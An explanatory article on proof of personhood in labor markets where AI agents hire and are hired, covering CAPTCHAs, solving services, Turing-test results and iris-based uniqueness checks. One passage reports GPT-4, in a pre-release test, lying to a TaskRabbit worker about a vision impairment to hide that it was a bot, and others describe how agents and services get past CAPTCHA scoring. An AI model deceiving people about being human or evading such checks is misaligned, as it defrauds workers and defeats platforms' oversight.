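# Proof of personhood in labor markets where AI agents hire and are hired

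## Labor markets with AI agents on both sides, and what a human check can show

Proof of personhood refers to methods of showing that a person is behind an online account or request, and usually also that each account belongs to a different person. These methods include puzzles that are hard for programs to solve, face or iris scans, government documents, vouching by acquaintances, and cryptographic credentials that let holders prove they are human without giving their names. Websites have used the simplest methods for more than twenty years, mostly to keep out spam.

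Proof of personhood is harder to apply in labor markets, because AI agents now take part as both buyers and sellers. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal with little step-by-step direction. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, describes systems that take a general instruction, then make and carry out plans that involve dealing with other parties. In a labor market, that can mean bidding for a job, doing it, hiring somebody else to do it, or paying for it. Some agents work through an ordinary web browser, typing and clicking as a person would, so a platform that records only clicks may be unable to tell an agent from a person. Whether a check for a human helps depends on what the people relying on it want to find out, which differs among buyers, workers and platforms.

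### Who hires whom

Buyer and seller can each be a person or an agent, which gives four pairings. They are at very different stages.

In the established market, people hire people. The freelance marketplace Upwork (2026) counted 763,000 active clients at the end of June 2026, 4% fewer than a year before, and about $4 billion of work passes through the site each year, according to Upwork's *Newsroom*. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. Many of the freelancers also use AI tools for the work they are hired to do, so "person hires person" describes only who made the contract, and an AI may have done some or all of the work.

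A person can also hire an agent. *‘Reverse Recruiter’ Startup Wants You to Pay* (Dellinger, July 2026) describes Refer, a startup that offers job seekers an agent named Lia. Lia finds openings, drafts an introduction and emails it to the hiring manager. If the job seeker is hired, they owe 20% of their first month's salary. Refer claims more than 5,000 interviews and more than 2,000 participating employers. If paying for any software that completes a task counts as hiring it, people already hire agents routinely. Hiring one on something like a contractor's terms, with a fee that depends on the result, seems newer, and Refer's own figures don't reliably show how common it is.

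A small number of AI agents hire people. In *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026), Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, said that clients' agents had been posting job ads for tasks they could not finish alone, so far without much success. *AI Agents Are Posting Job Ads on Upwork* (CDO Magazine, 2026) adds that the volume was still small. RentAHuman, a marketplace built for agents to hire people, has more than 787,000 worker profiles but far fewer agents looking to hire. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) collected public listings from such markets on May 31, 2026 and found 779 that advertised an actual task, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labeled as coming from a human and 72 as coming from an agent or bot, and the 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Users or platforms supply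 the labels, so the split is rough.

Markets where AI agents hire other agents exist mostly as announcements. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened one on June 30, 2026. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reports an executive's forecast of a trillion-dollar market within five years but gives no usage figures. Chainlink's *Agent Labor* describes a job board where agents post work, other agents do it, and a language model decides whether the result deserves payment. Its developers have shown only a hackathon demonstration, with the review step simulated on a single machine. Researchers also study such markets in simulation, as in *Diagon* (2026).

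Payment records give some idea of the real volume. x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for a web resource at the time of the request, using digital tokens worth a dollar each. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, the main blockchain they studied, between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in all. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circled inside a closed group of wallets. Another 64% moved within a cluster of wallets that had a common funder or suspiciously similar addresses. Some of that 64% may be honest bookkeeping by companies that hold wallets for their customers, but it is not trade between independent parties. By value, at most $20.3 million was not provably circular, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name. Even $20.3 million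 is only about half a percent of the value of a year's work on Upwork, and x402 is intended for buying data, software calls and computing time, which are not quite labor.

The pairings are not clearly separated. Upwork has built a connection that lets both clients' and freelancers' AI tools access its marketplace. A contract between two people may then consist largely of two programs exchanging messages, with the people checking in occasionally.

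### A job for 500 reviews

Suppose a retailer is choosing among twenty electric kettles. Its AI purchasing agent commissions 500 reviews, 25 for each kettle, and specifies that they must be "written by people". A review company's agent wins the job with a low bid and subcontracts it to account holders on a freelance platform. A third agent, also the retailer's, reads the reviews and decides which kettles to stock. Writing the reviews is the only step that requires a person, and only because the buyer asked for it.

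An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. The retailer is the principal of the first and third agents, and the review company is the principal of the second. Economists have long used "principal" and "agent" for relationships in which the agent is human, such as owner and manager or client and lawyer. Hadfield and Koh argue that a problem with human agents also applies to software: a principal cannot write instructions for every case, just as two firms cannot write a complete contract, so an agent may pursue something its principal did not intend. For example, the retailer wanted to know which kettles people like, but it asked for 500 texts.

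A principal need not be a person in the sense used in proof of personhood. The law treats companies as persons because they can own things and owe money. Here, as in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), "person" means a human being. The retailer can sign a contract, and a creditor can sue it, but it has no face to scan. AI agents are currently persons in neither sense. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (JURIST, 2026) points out that no legal system recognizes a hiring agent as a person, so an unpaid worker has to look for the principal.

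A human check adds two more roles. An issuer examines a person and grants a credential, and a verifier asks for proof of it. The freelance platform is a verifier when it admits a reviewer based on a credential issued elsewhere. The issuer might be a company that scans irises or, in one example from Adler and colleagues, a state that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number. A platform that examines its own users is both issuer and verifier.

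Much of the checking is a defense against what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, in which one party gains influence or income by posing as many. Any system that counts its participants is vulnerable. In the standard account, published in 2002, John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed that strangers on a network cannot reliably prevent the attack unless a trusted authority vouches for who is who. They can set each other tasks that require effort or computing power, but a participant with more resources can pass under several names. In the review job, somebody with 25 accounts can write every review of one kettle and determine its rating. Adler and colleagues note that the labor of running that many accounts used to keep such schemes small. An AI system can now run them and give each its own style. The x402 figures have the same weakness because making many payments is cheap. Ling and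 colleagues calculate that the network fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583, and the payers did not bear even that cost.

### Six facts that a check might establish

If the retailer asks for proof that people were involved, it could be asking about any of these:

- Humanness: the party acting is a human being and not a program.
- Uniqueness: no person holds more than the permitted number of accounts or credentials.
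- Presence: the enrolled person is the one taking part at this moment.
- Authority: an identifiable or accountable principal has authorized an agent's act, within stated limits.
- Human origin: a person did the part of the work that the buyer is paying a person to do.
- Human judgment: a person made the decision, and had the relevant information, the time to weigh it and the power to decide otherwise.

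Each can hold while the next one fails. The first, humanness, holds if no program can pass the platform's sign-up test, because a human must then have opened each of the 500 accounts. But twelve people could have opened them all, at about forty accounts each, and the retailer would then have paid for the opinions of 500 people and received the opinions of twelve.

So the platform adds a face comparison and turns away anyone who has already enrolled. Now 500 accounts belong to 500 people. But they enrolled in March, and the reviews arrive in June. In between, some of them have lent their logins to a relative or rented them to an operator whose software runs 200 accounts at once. The enrollment record still accurately shows who signed up, but the retailer needs to know who is writing the reviews.

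A live check before each review would narrow that gap. But even if the check works and all 500 people are at their own screens, the agents may have exceeded their authority. The retailer may have told its purchasing agent to spend no more than $1,000 when the agent promised $2,000, or the review company may never have allowed its agent to subcontract. Authority depends on the agents in the chain and whoever they act for, so no check on the reviewers can establish it, however strict. The reviewers may do the work honestly and then find that nobody accepts responsibility for paying them.

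Even if both companies have approved what their agents did and the reviewers are present, each reviewer could ask a chatbot for eighty casual words about a kettle and paste in the result. Human origin would then fail, though exactly when it fails depends on what the buyer was paying for. A reviewer who used the kettle for a week and let an AI tool tidy the grammar has probably delivered what the retailer needed, while one who typed every word by hand about a kettle they never saw probably hasn't. "Written by people" fits the second reviewer better, which suggests that the purchasing agent wrote a bad specification.

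In the final case, 500 people use the kettles and report what they think. The third agent reads the reports and places the order, so no person decides what goes on the shelf. The retailer could have a manager approve the list. But if that manager sees only the final ranking, has one minute to review it, and can't change the order, the retailer gets a signature without the judgment it normally represents.

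Passing a later test among the six does not imply passing the earlier ones. If one reviewer tries all twenty kettles and writes all 500 reviews under different names, the reviews have human origin but not uniqueness. A purchasing agent that buys within a budget its principal has signed acts with authority even when no one is awake.

### Which fact each party needs

Like a survey buyer, the retailer pays to learn what people think. Text from a program is nearly worthless for that purpose, no matter whose account it came through, so the retailer needs text written by people. It also has an interest in uniqueness, because twelve responses are a sample of twelve only if they come from twelve different people.

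The platform cares most about uniqueness. Adler and colleagues explain that a service that can limit accounts per person can offer each person one and keep out anyone it has already banned. The platform worries less about whether a chatbot helped with a particular review, as long as its client does not complain. The people most likely to ask for human judgment are those affected by the decision, such as a manufacturer whose kettle the third agent dropped and who wants to appeal to somebody who can reverse the decision.

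Workers want to know who will pay. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 tasks on RentAHuman in February 2026 and found that 99 had been posted through channels meant for software. The site's data listed the poster as "human" for all 99. A person may have been directing some of that software, but a worker had no reliable way to tell. (The share is far above the 72 in 779 that YeckehZaare found in May, partly because Mehta and Deshkumar went by the channel and YeckehZaare went by the label.) Arguably, workers should ask about an agent's authority to act for someone rather than whether the poster is human, because an agent with a named and solvent principal is a safer employer than an anonymous human. The buyer would have to prove that authority, but the markets mostly check workers instead. In YeckehZaare's sample, requesters asked for proof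 of the worker's identity in 241 of the 779 listings, or 31%, while workers had only a label that the requester or the platform had filled in.

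## Tests meant to tell people from machines

Of the six facts, humanness is the one websites have tried to check the longest. The best-known check is the CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". It is a task that is easy for people but hard for programs, and that a computer can easily grade. The computer can grade answers without being able to do the task because it starts with the solution. For example, the software picks five letters, bends them, draws lines across them, and then compares what the visitor types with the letters it picked.

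In a 2003 paper, *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*, Luis von Ahn and three colleagues proposed tests based on hard AI problems, meaning problems that AI researchers have not yet solved. They argued that a CAPTCHA is useful whether or not it is broken, because it lets websites keep programs out while it holds, and breaking it advances AI. This arrangement suits AI research, but a website's defense lasts only as long as AI fails at a task that many people are trying to make it do.

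### From distorted text to invisible scores

The first tests asked people to read distorted text. Researchers used machine learning to break some versions as early as 2004, and by 2014 automated tools could read the text with more than 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023).

In 2008 von Ahn and another group of colleagues described reCAPTCHA, which, as *aCAPTCHA* (2026) recounts, used visitors' answers to digitize scanned text. Each visitor did a few seconds of unpaid transcription, typing two words, one with a known answer and one that text-recognition software had failed to read. The system graded the visitor on the known word and counted the other answer as a vote. Once enough visitors agreed on a reading, the system accepted it.

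Google introduced reCAPTCHA v2 in 2014, with an "I'm not a robot" checkbox and photo challenges as a fallback. A visitor might have to pick out the pictures of stairs in a grid of nine, or mark every square that contains part of a motorcycle in one large picture. Many of the pictures show traffic, and *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) mentions the suspicion that the answers help train self-driving cars. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a user study of reCAPTCHA v2, concludes that the system's true purpose is to collect free image labels and tracking data.

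Google's checkbox test already looked at cookies, browsing history and mouse movements, and showed picture puzzles only if these signals were inconclusive. The next version, reCAPTCHA v3, has no puzzle. It scores each visit from 0.0 to 1.0, and the website decides what to do with low scores. The default cutoff is 0.5. Turnstile, from the internet company Cloudflare, also checks the browser in the background. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) examined the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites and found at least one of four major anti-bot services on 35,786 of them. Of those sites, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3. Sites often put such checks only on sign-up and login pages, so the true number of sites using them is higher.

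With device attestation, the manufacturer of a phone or computer vouches that the device is genuine. Apple devices can skip some puzzles this way, using Privacy Pass tokens. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, points out that such a token does not show whether a person is there.

Over about twenty years, websites shifted from testing what visitors can do to judging the browser and device they use. They still use puzzles, partly because some real people get low scores from these checks and sites need another way to test them.

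### Programs that pass

By 2024 programs had caught up with people on the image grids. Plesner and colleagues tested a program on Google's reCAPTCHA v2 demonstration page in series of 50 to 100 sessions. Its final version always got through, whereas earlier programs had managed 68% to 71%. It had to solve an average of 2.71 challenges per session, compared with 3.50 for a human tester using the same browser setup. With a single tester, that difference could easily be chance. Much of the program's success came from using a real user's cookies and browsing history, which lowered its average from 8.38 challenges to 2.71.

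Some providers have moved to puzzles that combine seeing with reasoning. A visitor might have to find the yellow lowercase letter in a jumble of letters and solid shapes, then click on its uppercase form. *VIPER Strike* (Qi, He et al., 2026) tested a program on 1,000 such puzzles from each of six commercial providers. The program got between 86.5% and 98.5% right, depending on the provider, and ten human participants got between 87.6% and 95.4%. It beat the people on three of the six providers' puzzles and took 8.3 seconds per puzzle, compared with 7.0 for the people. The test used saved images, so the providers had no chance to judge the program's behavior. On the other hand, the program used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model that got at most 31% right on its own, and much stronger models have come out since.

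Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, tested a program on Google's live demonstration page without borrowed cookies or history. It passed all 100 sessions, with a median time of 35.2 seconds, and solved 87.9% of the 206 puzzles at the first attempt. They also simulated a year in which the CAPTCHA's operator altered its images every month to fool the program. In some months the program's accuracy on the altered images fell almost to zero, but each time it recovered after retraining on them, to between 60% and 64% on average. An operator therefore can't assume that a bot that starts to fail will keep failing.

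The most favorable evidence for puzzles comes from *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight general-purpose AI models on ten kinds of puzzle built for the study. The models had to click and drag their way through simulated web pages without special solving software. On clean pages, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% and the worst solved 9.4%. On harder versions of five of the puzzles, the best result was 62%. When the clicks and drags also had to fit a plausible process of solving, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24% on the same kinds of puzzle, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45%.

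Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Even at the older scores, an attacker could get in by retrying. If a site allows three independent tries, a program that solves 45% of puzzles gets in with probability 1 − 0.55³, or about 83%. Puzzles that the best model passes 62% of the time help a website only if people do much better on them.

Ousat and colleagues tested live defenses on their own login pages, using seven commercial solving services and eight AI browser agents. The services passed reCAPTCHA v2 in every trial, and the six that offered to solve Turnstile passed it every time. On average, the services passed reCAPTCHA v3 only 23% of the time, with individual rates ranging from 0% to 63%. A solving service works remotely and sends back an answer, whereas v3 scores the visit itself.

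An agent works inside the visitor's browser, so the researchers tested four agents and changed only the browser. v3 scored every agent at 0.1 in a fresh browser, even in a genuine copy of Chrome signed in to a new Google account. In a browser with a long-used Google account and ordinary history, the same agents passed 18 to 20 of 20 attempts, scoring 0.7 to 1.0 when they passed. In the few failures, the agent had not finished logging in. Changing the language model behind the agent did not change the verdict.

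In these tests, the score depended on the browser's past and hardly at all on who was operating it. A platform might therefore be unable to tell a freelancer who logs in personally from one who lets an agent take over the same browser. One product, Perplexity's Comet browser, did not fill in the login forms, but only because of its maker's safety policy, which websites could not enforce. The experiments covered only desktop Chrome, and Google can change its scoring at any time, so the exact scores may not hold elsewhere or later.

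### Answers for sale

A program that can't solve a puzzle can have a person solve it. Commercial services take a puzzle from a customer's software, pass it to a paid worker and return the answer within a minute or so. By 2010, as Porcelli notes, they charged as little as one dollar per thousand puzzles. Marti Motoyama and colleagues studied the trade that year and argued that a CAPTCHA should be judged by comparing the price of a solution with the value of what the CAPTCHA protects. Searles and colleagues describe these businesses as "sweatshop-like". At a dollar per thousand, a worker who takes ten seconds per puzzle brings in 36 cents an hour, before the service takes its share.

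Prices are still in the same range, with the seven services in *Broken Gates* charging between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand in 2026. Many now combine workers with software, and the customer can't see which produced an answer. Some services answered in 4 to 14 seconds, which suggests software, while others took between 40 seconds and two minutes. The difficult version of hCaptcha, another image puzzle, held up better than most. Only two of the seven services offered to solve it, and one of them succeeded 58% of the time.

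For a while, human labor was cheaper than AI. Salman and Bicakci list two earlier solvers that relied on commercial AI models and cost $2.40 and $3 to $13 per hundred puzzles, or $24 to $130 per thousand. A program that needed to pass as human could do so most cheaply by paying one. (Their own solver runs on local hardware and has no such fees.)

In one test, an AI model recruited a person to solve a CAPTCHA. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test the model for dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and asked for help with the CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4, which had been told to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a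 vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. The episode is an early case of an AI system seeking out human labor, but researchers operated the browser for the model and gave it hints, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 could have hired anyone by itself.

In all these cases a human solved the puzzle, but a correct answer could not show whether a human was making the request, which was the purpose of the test. Harder puzzles don't help much, because a worker can solve any puzzle that an honest visitor can. Some people also rent out entire verified accounts, which give the renter a lasting identity rather than a single answer.

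### Puzzles that people fail

Making puzzles harder also keeps out people. Searles and colleagues had 1,400 paid online participants solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of types then in use on popular websites. They compared the results with the performance of programs in earlier research:

| Type of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
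| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

The comparison is rough because the people and the programs solved different puzzles. For distorted text, the human figure is how often participants who saw the same image typed the same thing, and it rises to 73–93% if capitalization is ignored. But people did not clearly outperform the programs on any of the puzzles.

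Such a puzzle can slightly reduce the proportion of people among those a website admits. Porcelli puts the human share of web traffic in 2025 at 47%. If the visitors to a sign-up page have the same mix, and 81% of the people and 85% of the programs solve the image grid, the share of people among those who pass is 0.47 × 0.81 / (0.47 × 0.81 + 0.53 × 0.85), or about 46%. The site would also turn away almost a fifth of the people.

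People's accuracy dropped from 81.4% to 70.6% when Searles and colleagues switched hCaptcha from its easy setting to its difficult one. Older participants were slower on nearly every type of CAPTCHA, by an average of 0.09 seconds for each year of age. In a follow-up study, 174 of 574 people (30%) gave up before the end, even though they were being paid. Participants who met the puzzles while creating an account were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. Paid participants may not behave like a site's real visitors, but a labor platform would lose real workers even if far fewer people quit.

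Blind visitors can't use image puzzles, so reCAPTCHA offers a spoken version. Plesner and colleagues note that researchers had solved audio CAPTCHAs with up to 71% accuracy and that Google therefore limits how many a user can solve. Blind users who reach the limit may have no other way to pass, although attackers do. Invisible scoring removes the puzzle but can reject people for having too little browsing history, and they may never learn why.

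### Conversation as a test

A client who distrusts puzzles might prefer to chat with an applicant. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed conversation as a test of machines in 1950. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes a three-party version, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine at once and decides which is the human. If judges can't tell them apart, they will pick the machine as the human about half the time.

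Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with several systems. When they told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, so the judges did worse than chance. They picked Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. They picked GPT-4o, a baseline, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, at 23%.

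The conversations were short, and a client who questions an applicant about specialized work for an hour might do better. But the models were weaker than those available now. Jones said in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that people should be much less confident that a stranger online is human. A written profile gives a client even less evidence than a chat. A freelancer's profile is a form of self-presentation, and Porcelli cites a study in which 4,600 participants could not detect self-presentations written by a language model.

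### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders of CAPTCHAs can accept most of this and reply that even a beatable test is good enough if it makes abuse cost more than it earns, which is the standard Motoyama and colleagues proposed.

Requiring a solved puzzle deters attackers when each attempt is worth very little. Ousat and colleagues cite a count by the internet company Akamai of 193 billion attempts in one year to log in with stolen passwords. If each attempt had required a solved puzzle at one dollar per thousand, the attackers would have had to pay $193 million. Most stolen passwords don't work, so many of those attempts would have been worth less than a tenth of a cent.

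A paid job is worth much more. Suppose the retailer from the kettle example pays $1,000 for its 500 reviews, or $2 each, and somebody wants to use software to write all of them under 500 names. Solving the puzzles for 500 sign-ups would cost $2.50 at $5 per thousand, the highest price in *Broken Gates*. Failed attempts would add little to this. The service that beat reCAPTCHA v3 63% of the time charged at most $3 per thousand attempts, so each success would cost less than half a cent.

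An hCaptcha puzzle takes an honest reviewer 18 to 32 seconds, which is worth about 8 to 13 cents at $15 an hour. That is at least fifteen times what the attacker pays, so in this market the puzzle mostly burdens the people it should let in.

An attacker may not even have to pay the half cent when a site relies on invisible scoring. Getting a long-used Google account takes time or money, but Ousat and colleagues reused one account across different agents and defenses, so the cost per attempt shrinks with every use. A higher cutoff would not help, since the agents that completed their logins already scored about as well as real users. The researchers recommend tying trust to something an attacker can't easily move, for example through device attestation. An attacker might then need many phones, which cost far more than solved puzzles and could make a $2 review unprofitable to fake. The expense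 would deter attackers, but software can operate a genuine phone, so the site would still not know whether a person was there.

### When the abilities converge

A CAPTCHA must be easy enough for almost every person to pass and hard enough for almost every program to fail. Plesner and colleagues say a good one marks the boundary between "the most intelligent machine and the least intelligent human". It has to admit people who are tired, elderly, nearsighted or new to the language, and still stop the best program on sale. There may therefore be no suitable level of difficulty even while the average person is still better than any program at solving CAPTCHAs.

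Designers can still look for tasks at which people keep an advantage. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) pursues what it calls the "cognitive gap" between people and agents, and Qi and colleagues found that rewording the questions lowered their own program's success rate. Such gaps tend not to last, partly because a website needs tasks that it can explain in one line, produce in huge numbers and grade automatically, and tasks like that are also excellent for training programs. Salman and Bicakci's program had never learned to recognize taxis, but after training on ten pictures, roughly what two puzzles contain, it found 96% of them.

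Programs will keep improving, while people's eyesight and reasoning will stay about the same. So a site that wants lasting evidence that an applicant is human has to rely on something other than skill, such as the applicant's body, a government document or the word of people who know them.

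## Showing that each account belongs to a different person

Even if a CAPTCHA stopped every program, twelve people could still open all 500 reviewers' accounts. To prevent this, a platform has to check that each account belongs to a different person. It can look for evidence in people's physical traits, in government records, or in what other people know about them.

*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020), a review of proof-of-personhood systems, separates two conditions: no two people share an identifier, and no person can obtain more than one. Ordinary usernames meet the first, but a platform has to enforce the second to keep one reviewer from having forty accounts.

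Uniqueness also differs from legal identity, meaning the name, birth date and nationality by which a state identifies someone. A platform could know that 500 reviewers are 500 different people without knowing any of their names. It could also have a passport on file for every account and still have duplicates. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, points out that one documented life history doesn't rule out the same person having another. A fraudster can build a second identity around a name from a gravestone, and may need to fool or bribe only one official.

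### An iris scan, step by step

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, tries to verify that each user is a different person without asking for a name. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists three ways to get World's credential, World ID: take a selfie, submit a government document, or visit an Orb, the only option that involves an iris scan. Each company that accepts World ID chooses which level of verification to require.

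The Orb is a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises, as Torpey explains in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026). Software on the device turns each iris image into a string of bits, the iris code. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of part of World's whitepaper, describes the standard method. Filters pick out texture of a particular size and direction in each small region of the iris. The software records which of four phases the filter's response falls into and ignores the response's strength, because that changes with lighting and focus. World has since replaced parts of this method with neural networks.

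The system compares two codes by calculating the share of bits that differ. Codes from different eyes differ in about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. Codes from two pictures of the same eye also differ in some bits because of glare, eyelids or camera noise, so the operator sets a threshold and treats any pair below it as the same eye.

The Orb can't make this decision alone, because it requires comparing the new code with the codes of everyone who enrolled earlier. Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World, at first did the comparison on a server it ran, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*. In May 2024 the Worldcoin Foundation announced that it had moved the codes to a secure multi-party computation system and deleted the old codes.

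Secure multi-party computation lets several organizations calculate with data that none of them can read. In a simple version, two organizations store the digit 7 by splitting it into two digits whose sum ends in 7. One holds a random digit, say 9, and the other holds 8, since 9 + 8 = 17. Neither digit reveals anything on its own. If they split a second digit the same way, each can add its two pieces, and combining the results gives the last digit of the sum without exposing either original digit. Comparing iris codes takes a more elaborate calculation of the same kind.

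World's arrangement has changed several times. An outside audit, Least Authority's *World* (2024), examined a version that spread the codes over three computing nodes instead of two. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) lists the participants in the next version as the software company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a center at UC Berkeley. Biometric Update reports that neither World's foundation nor Tools for Humanity runs a node, and that the calculation returns only "match" or "no match". A thief who broke into one operator's systems would get meaningless fragments, though enough operators acting together could presumably rebuild the codes.

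If nothing matches, the person receives a World ID. Tools for Humanity says the Orb then deletes its data and leaves an encrypted copy on the user's device. The 2025 system can make up to 50 million comparisons per second, so checking a newcomer against everyone enrolled should take less than a second.

By July 2026 more than 39 million people had joined World and an Orb had verified more than 18 million of them, according to Eightco (2026), an investor in World's token. PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* gives the same figure for verified people. Axios had reported 17.9 million in April, so the number of verified people seems to have grown slowly. Regulators in several countries have ordered World to stop scanning, and Biometric Update reported in June that the company planned to cut back in most of its markets.

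### How often the system refuses an honest person

A newcomer who has never enrolled may still resemble someone who has. Let f be the false match rate, the probability that one comparison wrongly declares two different people to be the same. The newcomer passes one comparison with probability 1 − f and passes all N with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance of a wrongful refusal is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^N.

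Suppose f is 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. With 18 million people enrolled, the system has about a 0.18% chance of wrongly refusing the next honest person. With 8 billion enrolled, the chance is about 55%. Early members face almost no risk, but the system would still have wrongly refused about 16,000 honest people by the time it enrolled 18 million.

A false match rate of 10⁻¹⁰ is realistic for a single eye at a strict threshold. John Daugman, the Cambridge computer scientist who invented the standard iris code, calculates this rate in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* for a system that declares a match only when at most 29% of the bits disagree. Loosening the threshold to 35% raises the rate to one in 110,000. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested such predictions with 1.2 trillion comparisons and mostly found close agreement. At 28%, the strictest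 threshold it measured, it found one false match in 40 billion, while the prediction was one in 92 billion.

NIST took its images from two populations so far apart that nobody could belong to both. Earlier tests had compared images within one collection, and some of the "false" matches turned out to come from one person who had enrolled twice. Daugman mentions paid student volunteers who changed their names to enroll again, the same fraud that uniqueness checks are meant to prevent.

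The risk of a false match is higher in ethnic groups whose irises vary less in texture. Daugman's figures imply that, at the 28% threshold, the false match rate is more than fifty times as high at the low end of the range of variation as at the high end. A sample of West African irises fell near the low end.

A labor platform is more likely to have photographs of faces than iris scans, and faces are much worse for telling people apart. Daugman takes one false match in 1,000 comparisons as a good benchmark for face recognition under varied conditions. If the kettle platform compared each of its 500 reviewers with all the earlier ones at that rate, the last reviewer would have a 39% chance of being wrongly refused, and the platform would turn away roughly 100 honest people in all. Better photographs and a stricter threshold would help, but face recognition does badly with identical twins, whose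 irises differ as much as those of strangers.

Requiring both irises to match lowers the risk a great deal. If the two eyes' errors are independent, the false match rate falls from f to f². At Daugman's 29% threshold, f² is about 10⁻²⁰, so even one false match among 12 billion people would be unlikely.

This also causes more errors of the opposite kind, in which the system fails to recognize someone who has enrolled before and lets them enroll again. This risk, the false non-match rate, doesn't grow with the number of people enrolled, because only the person's own earlier record can reveal the repeat. NIST found in 2013 that some programs missed fewer than 1.5% of people when searching 1.6 million records with one eye, and about half as many with two. That improvement requires the system to count a match on either eye as a repeat. If both eyes have to match, a repeat enrollment succeeds when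 either eye fails to match, and the miss rate is roughly double that with one eye.

WorldDAO lists three pairs of error rates for a single eye: an early, cautious estimate by World for scanning outdoors, a system that Daugman described, and an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC that NIST had tested. Applying the formulas to them, again with independent errors, gives:

| Source of the error rates | False match rate, one eye | Honest person refused: one eye, 18 million enrolled | Honest person refused: both eyes must match, 8 billion enrolled | Repeat enrollment missed: both eyes must match |
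|---|---|---|---|---|
| World's early estimate | 1 in 1 million | nearly 100% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Daugman's system | 1 in 9 million | 86% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| NEC's algorithm | 1 in 100 million | 16% | under 0.0001% | 8.8% |

The rates come from different tests, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. It shows why the whitepaper concludes that a system for billions of people must require both eyes to match. The whitepaper put World's performance close to Daugman's, but independent measurements of the current system would be better evidence.

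These miss rates also apply only if the repeat visitor isn't trying to fool the scanner. Ford notes that hackers have made contact lenses with iris patterns. If both eyes have to match for the system to recognize a repeat visitor, wearing one such lens could be enough to avoid recognition, unless the scanner detects it.

Operators can also have a person compare the two sets of images in each match, to separate false matches from real duplicates before refusing anyone. World's design appears to make this difficult, since the calculation returns only a yes or no and the earlier person's images are on that person's phone. An honest applicant would have trouble proving that a match was false.

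### A register of more than a billion people

India's national identity program, Aadhaar, had to solve the same problem on a far larger scale. It started in 2009 and has enrolled more than 1.3 billion residents, according to GARP, an association of risk managers. Each person gives a name, address, date of birth, fingerprints and iris scans, and receives a 12-digit number.

The number gives access to welfare payments, so people had a reason to want several. The authority therefore compared every new enrollment with all existing ones before issuing a number, as Daugman recounts. For 1.3 billion people, that meant comparing about 850 million billion pairs.

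Ford argues that no single body part is enough to show that each account belongs to a different person. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, a new resident's iris would match 10,000 others in a database of a billion. Aadhaar therefore records ten fingerprints and two irises and flags a possible duplicate only if enough of them match an existing record. Ford's false match rate is much higher than Daugman's, but close to what Daugman predicts for a lenient threshold of 35%. A lenient threshold suits a phone, which compares its user with one stored record, but a register can choose a stricter one.

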